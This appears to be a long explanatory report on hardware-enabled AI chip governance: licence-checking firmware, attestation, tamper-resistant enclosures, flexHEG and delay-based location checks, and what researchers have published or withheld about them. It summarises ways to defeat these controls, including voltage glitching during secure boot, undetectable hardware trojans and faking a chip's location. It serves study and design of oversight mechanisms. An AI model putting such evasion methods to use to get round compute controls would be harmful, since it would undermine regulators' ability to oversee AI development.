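# What hardware-enabled AI governance research has published and withheld

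## What can be published about a chip governance mechanism

Hardware-enabled AI governance is a family of proposals for using features in or around AI chips to check or limit what people do with those chips. The chips are accelerators, the specialised data-centre processors that train large AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature that helps verify or enforce a rule about their use. Part of the appeal is that chips are easier to control than data or software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and computation comes in countable units. Existing law also leaves a gap. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the export rules themselves give officials no way to see where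 a chip goes after the sale or what its owner runs on it.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is an early account of how chips might fill that gap. It uses the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for mechanisms built into chips or associated hardware, and describes two uses for them. One is verification, which lets another party check a user's claim about what a chip did. The other is operating licences, which stop a chip from working unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing its permission.

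### A chip that stops when its licence runs out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out about the simplest licensed chip one could deploy. It goes through these steps:

1. The chip powers on and checks its firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device's own processors. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the chip refuses to start from code without a valid signature. The hardware block that makes this first check, and that holds the device's secret keys, is the root of trust: nothing underneath it checks *it*.
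2. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a counter that can only go up. Without this rollback protection, an owner could load an older, properly signed version that had no licence check.
3. The firmware looks for a licence, which is a small file containing a device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, signed by the regulator. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz.
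4. The firmware accepts the licence if the device number is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and the signature fits the regulator's public key.
5. The chip records the licence as used, starts work and counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another.

Attestation gives even a distant regulator reason to believe that a given chip runs this firmware. It is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. The chip signs with its private key, and anyone with the manufacturer's list of public keys can check the signature. In Petrie's design, the statement would also show that the version counter has increased and that the owner is using licences rather than hoarding them.

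A regulator cannot tell from a licence of this sort what the chip computed. Confidential computing comes closer to showing that. It runs work inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Kohlbrenner, Shinde and colleagues (2020), who argue for open versions of the technology, list the usual guarantees: nobody can read or tamper with the code and data, and a remote party gets proof of both protections. An AI developer could then let an auditor confirm which software ran on which data without handing over the whole machine.

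All of this assumes that nobody physically tampers with the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment when it checks the signature. On a chip without defences against this, the check can wrongly pass. A secure enclosure is meant to protect against such tampering. It is a physical casing that either shows that someone has tampered with it (tamper-evident) or reacts, for example by erasing keys or permanently disabling the chip (tamper-responsive). A typical tamper-responsive design runs a fine conductive mesh through the walls and measures its resistance, which changes when a drill or probe cuts the mesh. A secure enclosure is different from a "secure enclave", a common name for the protected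 area in confidential computing, which has no casing of its own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the most ambitious proposal in the field, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which would put the AI chip in a secure enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what goes in and out.

### The disclosure checklist

Most of what the designer of the licensed chip could publish about it falls under six items. Publishing any of them would help some people and harm others, and who those people are differs from item to item.

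| Item | In the licensed chip | Who gains from publication | Who might be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The boot sequence, the licence fields, the rule for halting | Regulators and outside engineers, who can judge whether the idea works | The manufacturer, if the description gives away trade secrets |
| Threat model | Which attackers the chip must resist: a smuggler, a company, a state | Buyers and treaty partners, who learn what the protection leaves out | The regulator, because attackers learn the same thing |
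| Code and chip design files | Firmware source, circuit descriptions, the layout of the silicon | Auditors looking for bugs and back doors | The manufacturer, whose rivals can copy; chip owners, while a bug stays unfixed |
| Build and signing process | How source code becomes signed firmware, and who holds the keys | Anyone trying to match a chip's firmware to the published source | Key holders, who become targets for theft or pressure |
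| Physical protection details | Where the sensors sit, what triggers erasure | Outside testers, and buyers who otherwise have only the vendor's word | Everyone relying on the enclosure, if attackers can plan before opening one |
| Test results | Which attacks evaluators tried, and at what cost | Buyers and regulators | Users of chips already in the field, if the results double as instructions |

Publishing the build and signing process matters because outsiders need it to check that a chip runs the published source code. An attestation report typically identifies firmware by a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact file. Unless outsiders can rebuild that exact file from the source code, they can't tell whether the chip is running the published code or something else. Publishing the process also shows how many people it would take to cheat. Petrie worries equally about someone stealing the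 manufacturer's key and about an employee adding a back door before signing, and suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for obscurity

Cryptographers have a settled view on most of this list. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The practical reason is that keys are small and can be changed, while a leaked design is very hard to replace across thousands of devices. Relying instead on an attacker's ignorance of how a protection works is called security by obscurity.

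The licensed chip fits the principle well if we consider only its logic. The secrets are the regulator's signing key, the manufacturer's signing key and the private key in each device, so an attacker who has read all the firmware still cannot forge a licence. If the regulator's key leaks, the repair is unpleasant but possible, because Petrie's design keeps the matching public key in the firmware, which the manufacturer can update.

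The enclosure is different because the attacker has the device that contains the key, and extracting the key is only a matter of time, skill and equipment. Andrew Huang, an open-hardware engineer, wrote in a 2022 post on his blog bunniestudios that nothing ultimately stops direct readout of stored secrets except erasing them when tampering begins. Physical protection increases the time, skill and equipment an attack requires. Anything that increases them further is worth having, including keeping the locations of the sensors secret.

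ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide for European certification from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives an attack more points the more time, skill, equipment, samples and inside knowledge it needs. The guide adds the points for finding the attack to those for repeating it from instructions, and a product counts as resistant to "high" attackers if the attack scores 31 or more. When scoring how hard the attack is to find, the guide gives no points for knowledge of the design if the design is public, 2 if customers get it under a non-disclosure agreement, and up to 9 if only a few individuals at the developer have it.

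An invented example shows how much confidentiality can affect a rating. Suppose an expert with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires chips at microscopic scale, needs more than a month to find an attack, which scores 15 points. A less skilled person with the same machine can repeat it in under a week, which adds 12. If the design is public, the total is 27, which ENISA's guide rates "moderate". If the attacker first needs information that the developer confines to particular teams, the guide adds 4 points, and the same chip scores 31, or "high". A vendor that publishes its design has to make up those points with better protection, which helps explain why few do. The guide itself only outlines the attacks and refers readers to the certification bodies for details. A companion document, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), also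 rates knowledge of the product, and it covers devices that are more like an enclosed accelerator than a smartcard is.

Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Neither firm has published much about its tamper-resistant features. Petrie and Aarne think this is because security by obscurity is common in a field where attackers have the advantage. They know of no publicly reported break of these devices, though someone did break an older IBM model.

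Secure chips usually come with non-disclosure agreements, partly for security but also for commercial reasons, several of which the bunniestudios post describes. A flaw in a chip can lose a cardholder the contents of a bank account, but it may cost the chipmaker tens of millions of dollars in recalls and damages, especially if the firmware can't be updated. The chipmaker therefore has little reason to help people look for flaws. Start-ups hope to be bought, and a buyer will pay less for designs that anyone can download. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other firms, bind their customers to secrecy about the manufacturing process. Cramium, a start-up that Huang was advising, wanted to be open but could not release the mask geometries, the patterns that the foundry prints onto silicon.

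These agreements can also prevent the disclosure of security flaws. Trezor, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, says in *Introducing Tropic Square* (2020) that its engineers found several critical flaws in a certified secure chip within a few weeks and without special hardware. It says the vendor declined to tell customers, and that the agreement Trezor had signed to get the documentation barred it from telling anyone. Outsiders cannot check this account because Trezor did not name the chip, and Trezor was announcing a rival company, Tropic Square, at the time. Tropic Square has since produced a chip, TROPIC01, which it thinks it can sell without secrecy, and its *Security Through Transparency* promises all design details without an agreement. Most competing designs are still closed, according to CNX Software's trade-press report *Tropic Square TROPIC01 is an auditable, open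 architecture, tamper-proof RISC-V secure element* (2025).

Huang argues in his post that secrecy is worthwhile when even a short delay to the attacker matters a lot, the owner controls who gets the hardware, and destroying a secret is better than letting it out. Military equipment meets all three conditions, while bank cards meet none. A licensed AI chip seems to meet them only in part. Regulators would certainly prefer a chip that stops working to one that escapes its restrictions, and a few months' delay might matter while AI is advancing quickly. But the chips would go, by design, to buyers the regulator does not trust, and a state could take apart as many as it liked. This seems a reasonable case for hiding sensor layouts for a while, but a poor one for hiding the firmware or the threat model.

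### Whether the chip matches the published design

Even if the designer publishes everything, a reader can check the design for back doors but cannot confirm that the chip in a particular server follows that design. Someone could alter or swap the chip during file transfer, mask-making, fabrication, packaging or delivery. Attestation cannot rule this out, because the suspect chip itself produces the signature.

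One answer, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for the guarantee processor, is to compare the open design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The scans with fine enough resolution usually involve grinding or etching the chip away and photographing it in an electron microscope, so the inspector destroys what she inspects and can only take a sample. Say that someone has altered a share f of the chips and the inspector picks n of them at random from a much larger stock. Each pick is a good chip with probability 1 − f, all n are good with probability (1 − f)^n, and the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

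1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance of finding an altered chip is about 95%. The size of the stock hardly affects this, which helps when there are 100,000 chips to inspect, but the share of altered chips affects it a great deal. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, 300 inspections find one about 26% of the time, and getting back to 95% means destroying nearly 3,000 chips. Sampling is therefore a decent defence against large-scale cheating, which training a frontier model in secret would probably require, but a weak one against a handful of altered chips in important positions. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) similarly notes that taking apart a few chips from a foundry does not show that the rest of the batch is unaltered.

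The formula also assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The team studied electron-microscope images of four chips made at feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Chip designers build circuits from a library of standard cells, and in every library the team found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or nearly the same, from the back of the chip. In most pairs, one cell computes the logical opposite of the other. The problem was markedly worst at 28 nanometres, and AI chips use much smaller feature sizes. By swapping such cells, the team designed a back door for Ibex, an open-source processor core. The back door gives an attacker unauthorised privileges, and this kind of inspection would not reveal it.

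If the inspector spots an altered chip only half the time, the 95% chance above falls to about 78%. If she can never spot it, the chance is zero whatever the sample size. The result holds only for these images, and the team notes that more expensive imaging or electrical tests might tell the cells apart. They also suggest leaving the look-alike cells out when laying out the chip. If the layout were published, outsiders could check that the designer had done so.

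Publication makes the inspection possible because it gives the inspector a design to compare the photographs with. Without the design, she can only compare chips with each other, which would miss a change made to all of them. But the comparison needs the layout, which foundry agreements tend to keep designers from releasing. A designer who can release only the circuit description gives auditors less to work with, but they can still test the chip's behavior. Huang's bunniestudios post suggests simulating the published circuit, feeding it garbage inputs, and looking for differences from the real chip, or overclocking parts of the chip to see whether they fail where the design predicts. Such tests limit what a saboteur can do unnoticed, though Huang says plainly that they cannot rule out a back door.

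### Withheld, never built, or not known

The checklist will have many blanks when filled in for a real publication, and these can have different causes. The author may be withholding the information, there may be nothing to publish because nobody has built the mechanism, or the information may exist elsewhere without the author having seen it.

Petrie's licensing paper leaves out details for several reasons. It contains no firmware because none had been written; Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. For the same reason, it says little about protecting the halting mechanism, which would depend on the implementation. The manufacturer had details of the AI chip's architecture, but they were not public. Petrie also says he does not know how much protected memory is left for recording used licences on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the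 time, and Nvidia has not published that information.

Many proposed mechanisms have never been built. Ansari sorts 20 of them by readiness and rates on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. CNAS said that hardware security strong enough for hostile settings was still missing, and expected leading firms to need between 18 months and four years to develop it. When a mechanism is at that stage, a lack of test results is not a sign of secrecy. However, Ansari's ratings rest on public documents, so a mechanism already working in a government laboratory would get the same low score as one that nobody had started. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of private US government work on hardware security. Calling something withheld requires some sign that it exists, such as a product on sale, a certificate, a non-disclosure agreement,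 or an author's remark about having left it out.

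## 2023 to mid-2024: the first reports describe mechanisms without building them

The field's founding texts, which appeared between March 2023 and mid-2024, described mechanisms without building them. They covered chips that log their own work, stop without a licence or show roughly where they are, and gave estimates of how long it would take somebody else to build them. Most of the blanks on the disclosure checklist at this stage reflect the fact that nothing existed to disclose. In two places, however, an author recommended secrecy, once for the tests that inspectors would run and once for newly found flaws.

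### Chips that log their own training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how governments could enforce a rule on large training runs, at home or under a treaty. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) A permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same chips and differ only in code and data, so an inspector needs some record of what the chips did. The design works like this:

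1. At random moments the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the piece of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, held in its memory. If the owner knew the moment in advance, she could swap in fake weights just before it.
2. The owner stores the copy, and the firmware records a hash of it. Only the original weights will match the hash later.
3. The owner also keeps a "training transcript" with the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
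4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and check the matching transcripts. On a cluster that both sides trust, they rerun short stretches of the training to see whether one saved version really leads to the next.
5. Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, because an owner could otherwise train on chips she never declared.

The number of inspections follows from the same arithmetic as the search for altered chips. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s who squeezes a run of about 10^25 operations into 30 days. The run occupies roughly 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the stock. If each chip logs once every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips hold a snapshot by the end, so a randomly chosen chip gives the run away with a probability of about 3.6%. Inspecting 63 chips a month then catches the run with probability

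1 − (1 − 0.036)^63 ≈ 90%.

That comes to about 770 inspections a year. Smaller runs are much harder to find, so for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the same owner would face about 24,300 a year. A snapshot is incriminating only if it dates from after the run passed the legal limit, so Shavit gives these odds for runs that reach twice the limit. He also estimated that watching ten million faster chips around the world for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

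Step 4, checking the training transcript, is the hard part. Researchers had proposed ways to do this, but others had already fooled the early versions. Shavit's problem is harder because his cheater knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more computing power on the forgery than on the original training. He left a secure method to future work. He also had no reliable way for firmware to tell AI training from other workloads such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. He called his proposal a "high-level solution design".

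In Shavit's stated threat model, the adversary will cheat only if she can still appear compliant, but she may have government hackers working for her. Shavit assumes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, and he relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards.

Shavit is also the first of these writers to recommend open hardware. An inspecting country may not trust the company that designed a chip, or may suspect that someone tampered with the chip in transit. Shavit suggests that chip designers use an open-source root of trust, so that governments can check the design for back doors themselves. He points to Google's OpenTitan project and to Caliptra, a root of trust that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to integrate.

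An owner has to commit to a transcript before knowing how inspectors will check it. Shavit thinks inspectors could build up a secret collection of tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret. Secret tests can be consistent with open hardware because they are a bit like keys. If one leaks, an inspector can write another, whereas a chip design stays in the field for years. But outsiders can't judge how good the secret tests are, and a country that fails one may reasonably ask to see it.

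### The CNAS security module

On 8 January 2024, CNAS released a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank (CNAS, 2024). The report started from an existing problem, the smuggling of AI chips past American export controls, whereas Shavit had started from a future treaty.

The reports base much of their case on existing commercial technology. iPhones block unauthorised apps from being installed, Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS concluded that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips had many of the necessary features, and sketched an example architecture that would add the missing ones, to motivate further investigation.

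The core of the sketch is a hardened "security module" on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date, and that the chip has an operating licence where the rules require one. If any check fails, the module stops the chip from working. It also supports attestation.

Because the firmware must be up to date, owners have to install the manufacturer's fix when someone finds a flaw, as the old version no longer passes. This gives a regulator a way to repair a mechanism after the chips have been sold, even if their owners would rather keep it broken. It also gives whoever decides which version is current some control over every chip with the module, including chips that need no licence.

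How strong the module has to be depends on who has the chip. CNAS distinguished three settings:

- In a **minimally adversarial** setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. American technology companies are a typical example.
- In a **covertly adversarial** setting, they will spend substantial sums but still don't want anyone to catch them. A shell company buying for somebody else might behave like this.
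- In an **openly adversarial** setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out. This is the case of a hostile state.

The examples come from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Aarne that borrows the scheme. The difference between the second and third settings determines what kind of enclosure is worth buying. A seal that shows tampering deters a shell company if inspectors visit occasionally, but it doesn't deter a state that doesn't mind a broken seal or won't let inspectors in.

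CNAS therefore proposed a staged rollout. Manufacturers could first add an early operating licence through a firmware update, as an extra precaution on chips already bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident devices would come next, and later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, which reduces the need for inspections. The estimate of 18 months to four years is for the hardware security, which CNAS considered the main technical challenge. It expected closing the remaining gaps in the architecture to take only moderate effort.

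### Licences, back doors and paid attackers

CNAS argued that verification and enforcement can both work in the open, without secret monitoring or back doors. Users would make the claims to be verified themselves, for instance about how much computation a training run used, and wouldn't have to reveal their data. Enforcement would rely on licences that expire on terms both sides know beforehand.

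The mechanisms do differ from a secret back door, but that difference won't satisfy everybody. A blogger who writes as struct (2024) compared the CNAS and RAND proposals to digital rights management, the technology that limits what buyers can do with films and software, and found the design and enforcement very similar. An owner whose chip stops without somebody else's signature has given up some control, even if the seller explained this openly. A buyer in a rival country would also have to trust that the module does nothing more, a worry that came up again in China's reaction to such proposals. Publishing the module's design would ease only the part of this worry that concerns the design. The flexHEG proposals required open source from August 2024 for roughly this reason.

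CNAS proposed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, have outsiders attack the hardware through red-teaming programmes, in which hired experts try to break a system, and bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw. As a first step, it suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of AI chips already on sale. The prize could start at once because no governance mechanism had to be built first. It would also give money and some official approval to security research that non-disclosure agreements often discourage.

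In the summary on its website, CNAS does not say whether winners of the public prize could publish what they found, or how long the manufacturer would have to fix it. The summary also asks the Commerce Department to work with the intelligence agencies on threat models for particular export destinations, but does not say who could read them.

Two other recommendations are relevant to who would own the eventual code. CNAS asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to create technical standards and reference implementations, which are working examples that companies can copy. These would presumably have to be available to the whole industry, though not necessarily to the public. But CNAS expected the large majority of development to happen inside the firms that make and sell AI chips. To encourage this, it suggested an "advance export market commitment", in which the government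 promises firms access to foreign markets if they add certain security features. As the summary describes it, the commitment would not require firms to show anyone their firmware.

Some related working code did exist. Wired reported, in a story excerpted by CNAS (2024), that researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security had built a demonstration in November 2023 that used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. The demonstration is useful, but the processor was not an AI accelerator, and the scheme restricted a model rather than a chip.

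### RAND's two proposals and Petrie's version of one

Ten days after the CNAS report, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, according to a copy of its web page at Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions "to exempt items" otherwise classified under two export-control categories, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The Commerce Department had asked for such proposals, and a chip that could enforce its own limits might be safe to sell where an ordinary one was not.

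One of RAND's two mechanisms is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence to keep working. Petrie credits Kulp's team and CNAS with proposing it, and takes several practical points from RAND's version. A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. An owner may try to tamper with the meter that counts the chip's work, so the chip should take several readings and compare them. The most worrying attacks are cheap ones that someone could repeat on thousands of chips, since one jailbroken chip is of little use for training a frontier model.

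The other mechanism, the fixed set, limits which chips can be networked together. Large training runs need many chips exchanging data very quickly. Shavit reports that an H100 could exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, compared with 64 for a gaming card of the same period. If a chip can connect at high speed only to a fixed group of others, a university can still use the group for ordinary research, but a smuggler can't easily combine a hundred groups into one large cluster. The regulator doesn't have to meter anything or keep sending licences.

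The weakness of a fixed set is that it would restrict less if methods for training over slow connections improved. Shavit cites early work suggesting that such training was possible with low-bandwidth consumer chips, though it took substantial money and time. He had himself considered limiting connections as a way to exempt small research users from logging, but left open how an inspector would later confirm which chips had been connected to each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), whose authors include Kulp and Petrie, returns to both offline licensing and limits on interconnection.

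Petrie described the RAND and CNAS reports as broad overviews that did not detail a specific licensing design. He wrote his April 2024 paper to provide those details for the simplest version. Of these early reports, it is the closest to an engineering document. It describes the licence format and control flow, and lists eight kinds of attack, with a defence for most of them.

To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip has to remember which licences it has used, in memory that the owner can't rewind. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. Only the vendor knows how many an existing chip has to spare, but Petrie guesses that it might be tens or hundreds. If each licence burns one fuse, that number limits how many licences the chip can ever use. With 100 fuses, weekly licences would use them all in less than two years. Monthly licences would take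 over eight years, but a regulator who stopped issuing them might wait a month for the chips to halt, or longer if the owner had saved some up.

If a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie proposes that it create a new random request each time it starts, which the regulator then signs. The randomness stops the owner from replaying an old answer. But the regulator has to respond whenever a machine restarts, so the design is no longer very "offline".

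Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat a firmware-only design, but expects them to be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up that proposes building the off-switch into the chip itself, raises the same concern about sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie also wants auditors and red-teamers independent of the chipmakers to review the licensing design, because a manufacturer might care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers than about security.

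### Finding a chip by the speed of light

An export official may not need to stop a chip or know what it computes, as long as it hasn't gone to China. IAPS looked at how a chip could show this. Satellite positioning is a poor choice: researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and data centres tend to block the real ones. IAPS preferred to measure delay. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the one-way trip takes T milliseconds, the chip is at most

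D = 200 × T kilometres

from the landmark.

IAPS illustrated this with real measurements between data centres, though it didn't test any AI chips. The average one-way time from Tokyo to Osaka was 4.665 milliseconds, so a chip with that delay is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and almost certainly not in China. From Shanghai to Osaka the average was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. A chip with that delay could be in China or elsewhere, and a regulator could investigate.

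Someone could beat the speed of light in fibre by sending the signal part of the way by laser or radio. Using the speed of light in a vacuum allows for this, but it widens the area where the chip could be. The same Tokyo chip could now be up to 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, and Shanghai is roughly that far away. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought the stricter rule might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. Internet routes are also erratic. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

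IAPS openly described three ways an owner could cheat. The owner can add delay, either to enlarge the possible area until it covers both the permitted and the forbidden place, or selectively, to shift the apparent position. The owner can also cut delay by leasing "dark fibre", a private line without the usual congestion. IAPS priced one between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The third way is to take over the landmarks. In earlier research that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of them moved the apparent location by about 700 kilometres.

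The selective trick works only if the attacker knows where the landmarks are, which would be a reason to hide them, but IAPS doesn't propose this. It also left the cryptography open, including where the keys would be stored and which protocol would authenticate the chip. It still estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and thought it worth having even if it caught only careless smugglers. Chip vendors have since put location checks into use.

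### What the texts disclosed

The table applies the checklist to four of the five texts. It omits RAND's paper because Petrie and IAPS describe that paper too generally to fill the rows. The CNAS column is based on the summary on CNAS's website.

| Item | Shavit | CNAS | IAPS | Petrie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Logging, transcripts, inspections, chip directory | Functions of the security module | Delay test and landmark servers | Licence format and full control flow |
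| Threat model | Cheaters who want to appear compliant, including states | Three adversarial settings | The same three settings, with ways to cheat | Eight kinds of attack |
| Code and chip design files | None | None; existing chips had only parts of the architecture | None | None |
| Build and signing process | Chipmaker signs only firmware that logs | Manufacturer or regulator renews the licence key | A secret key in each chip; protocol undecided | Chipmaker signs firmware; regulators sign licences |
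| Physical protection details | Tamper-evident packaging, without a design | Stages from tamper-evident to tamper-proof | Left to other research | Desirable extra, without a design |
| Test results | Calculated inspection rates | None; proposes red-teaming and a prize | Example using measured delays | None |

The first reports relied largely on what vendors had chosen to publish about their AI chips. Petrie's case that the H100 could support licensing rests on two sentences in an Nvidia product brief. They mention rollback protection, which requires secure memory, so he inferred that the chip has some. IAPS drew on an Nvidia white paper and a recorded talk, and could say only that AMD's chips "likely" had a suitable processor. Shavit cited Nvidia's public overview of the H100 and said that some chips might have the features he needed. These inferences are reasonable, but Petrie, IAPS and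 Shavit did not test any of them on a chip.

Shavit, IAPS and Petrie do not say that they left anything out for security reasons. Shavit hoped that a specific proposal would start a cycle of feedback and counter-proposals, which is an ordinary academic reason for publishing. The researchers were also a small group who knew each other and improved each other's drafts. Aarne worked on both the CNAS and the IAPS reports, IAPS thanked Kulp, Fist and Petrie for their input, and Petrie thanked Aarne and Kulp. Describing an attack on a system that nobody had built revealed little that an attacker could use.

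Petrie proposed a bug bounty for when there would be a mechanism to attack. It would reward researchers for disclosing flaws privately, possibly with the chipmakers paying, and governments might relax export controls on the chips if no serious flaws turned up. He gave no date after which the researchers could publish.

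## August 2024 to 2026: open source becomes a design requirement

The flexHEG proposal appeared in August 2024 in two versions. The shorter, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), is a memo of a few pages that does not call for an open design. In the longer, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report dated 23 August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) called for the whole mechanism to be open source. The flexHEG reports of 2025 kept that requirement.

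### The memo and the interim report

The memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the chip's checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. It also requires that the people who make the rules be able to change them without replacing the hardware. The memo lists candidate parts and rates their technological readiness from level 2 to level 6, on a scale where low numbers mean early research. The goal was level 7 or above, with "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025.

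The memo ends with an offer to let funders reuse its ideas and language in their own funding calls, but it does not require the finished design to be open source. Its closest requirement is that the rules come from a multilateral process.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, took up the idea the same year in a call for proposals, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The call asked applicants to read at least the memo and ideally the interim report. Applicants who read only the memo would not have learned from it that the design had to be open.

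In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues argued that the mechanism should be open so that outsiders can confirm that it does only what people expect, and that nobody can use it as a back door to spy on a chip or interfere with it without the owner's knowledge. The later reports repeat this reason. Firmware updates would be nearly the only thing a regulator sends to the device, and the owner could compile them from the public source code to check that the signed file matches. The device would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review, so she could run it with no network connection.

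They also expected openness to help security, because anyone could look for flaws, and compulsory updates would deliver the fixes. A proof of concept was already under way, with fully open hardware and software and a cost of less than $5,000 a unit.

However, a few passages in the same report consider hiding parts of the design. Petrie and colleagues thought that obfuscating the system that collects information from the AI chip might improve security. That is an odd part to obscure, since an owner who fears spying would want to inspect it first. One of their alternative designs would hide the secure processor (their name at the time for the guarantee processor) among the accelerator's other circuits, but they preferred a separate chip, partly because outsiders could audit it more easily.

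They would also allow secret tests of AI models. A company that writes such a test may not want the developer to see it, because the developer could train the model to pass. Under their scheme, the company encrypts the test and the developer encrypts the model so that only the secure processor can read them. Both sides check beforehand that the program on the processor will run the test and release only the result. Keeping the inputs secret while the program is open fits Kerckhoffs's principle well enough. A pass-or-fail answer also reveals at most one bit about the model each time. But as with Shavit's secret inspection tests, the developer has to trust that the hidden test is fair.

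### Why rival states would want an open design

The full proposal is a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, dated April 2025 and posted online that June. Part I is the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by the same four people as the interim report. Part II is the technical report by Petrie and Aarne. Part III, by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, covers treaties and other arrangements between states. In Part I the design has to be "fully open source and auditable", for reasons that one can set out in steps:

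1. A state will limit its own AI development only if it has good evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Letting foreign inspectors see everything would provide the evidence, but would also give away technical secrets.
2. A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only the conclusion. The major powers are unlikely to agree on anyone they would all trust with this, so flexHEG puts a device in the inspector's place.
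3. The device needs a lot of access to do the job. It can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and in some versions it can stop the chip.
4. A state with such devices in its data centres therefore has to worry about whoever designed them. The designer could spy on the state's chips or switch them off. It could also leave a hole that lets its own side cheat.
5. If the design is public, each state can hand it to its own experts and compare it with chips picked at random.

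Petrie and Aarne turn this into three of their 25 numbered design goals. Requirement 11 is that the device has no back doors for secret surveillance or control, which mainly protects the chip's owner. Requirement 12 is that it has no intentional security flaws that would let insiders get around the rules, which protects everyone else from an owner who has help from the designers. Requirement 13 is that third parties can verify that the system works as expected, so they don't have to take the designer's word that the first two are met.

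None of the three strictly requires open source. Petrie and Aarne offer it as one way to build trust, along with two others that designers could combine with it. One is to run the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect, and the user can lay out the same logic in different ways, which makes it hard for a saboteur in the factory to know where to tamper. The other is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers and use the majority result, so that the other two can outvote a single compromised processor.

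Aarne and Petrie answer the usual objection that publishing helps attackers in a footnote about factory inspections, which they also want to make public. They argue that publication would mostly help independent reviewers, because the main attackers are the participating states, which would presumably know how the inspections work anyway. This argument is strong for a treaty that all the relevant states help to design, but weaker for chips that one country sells to another under export controls, because the buyer takes no part in the design and would learn something from publication.

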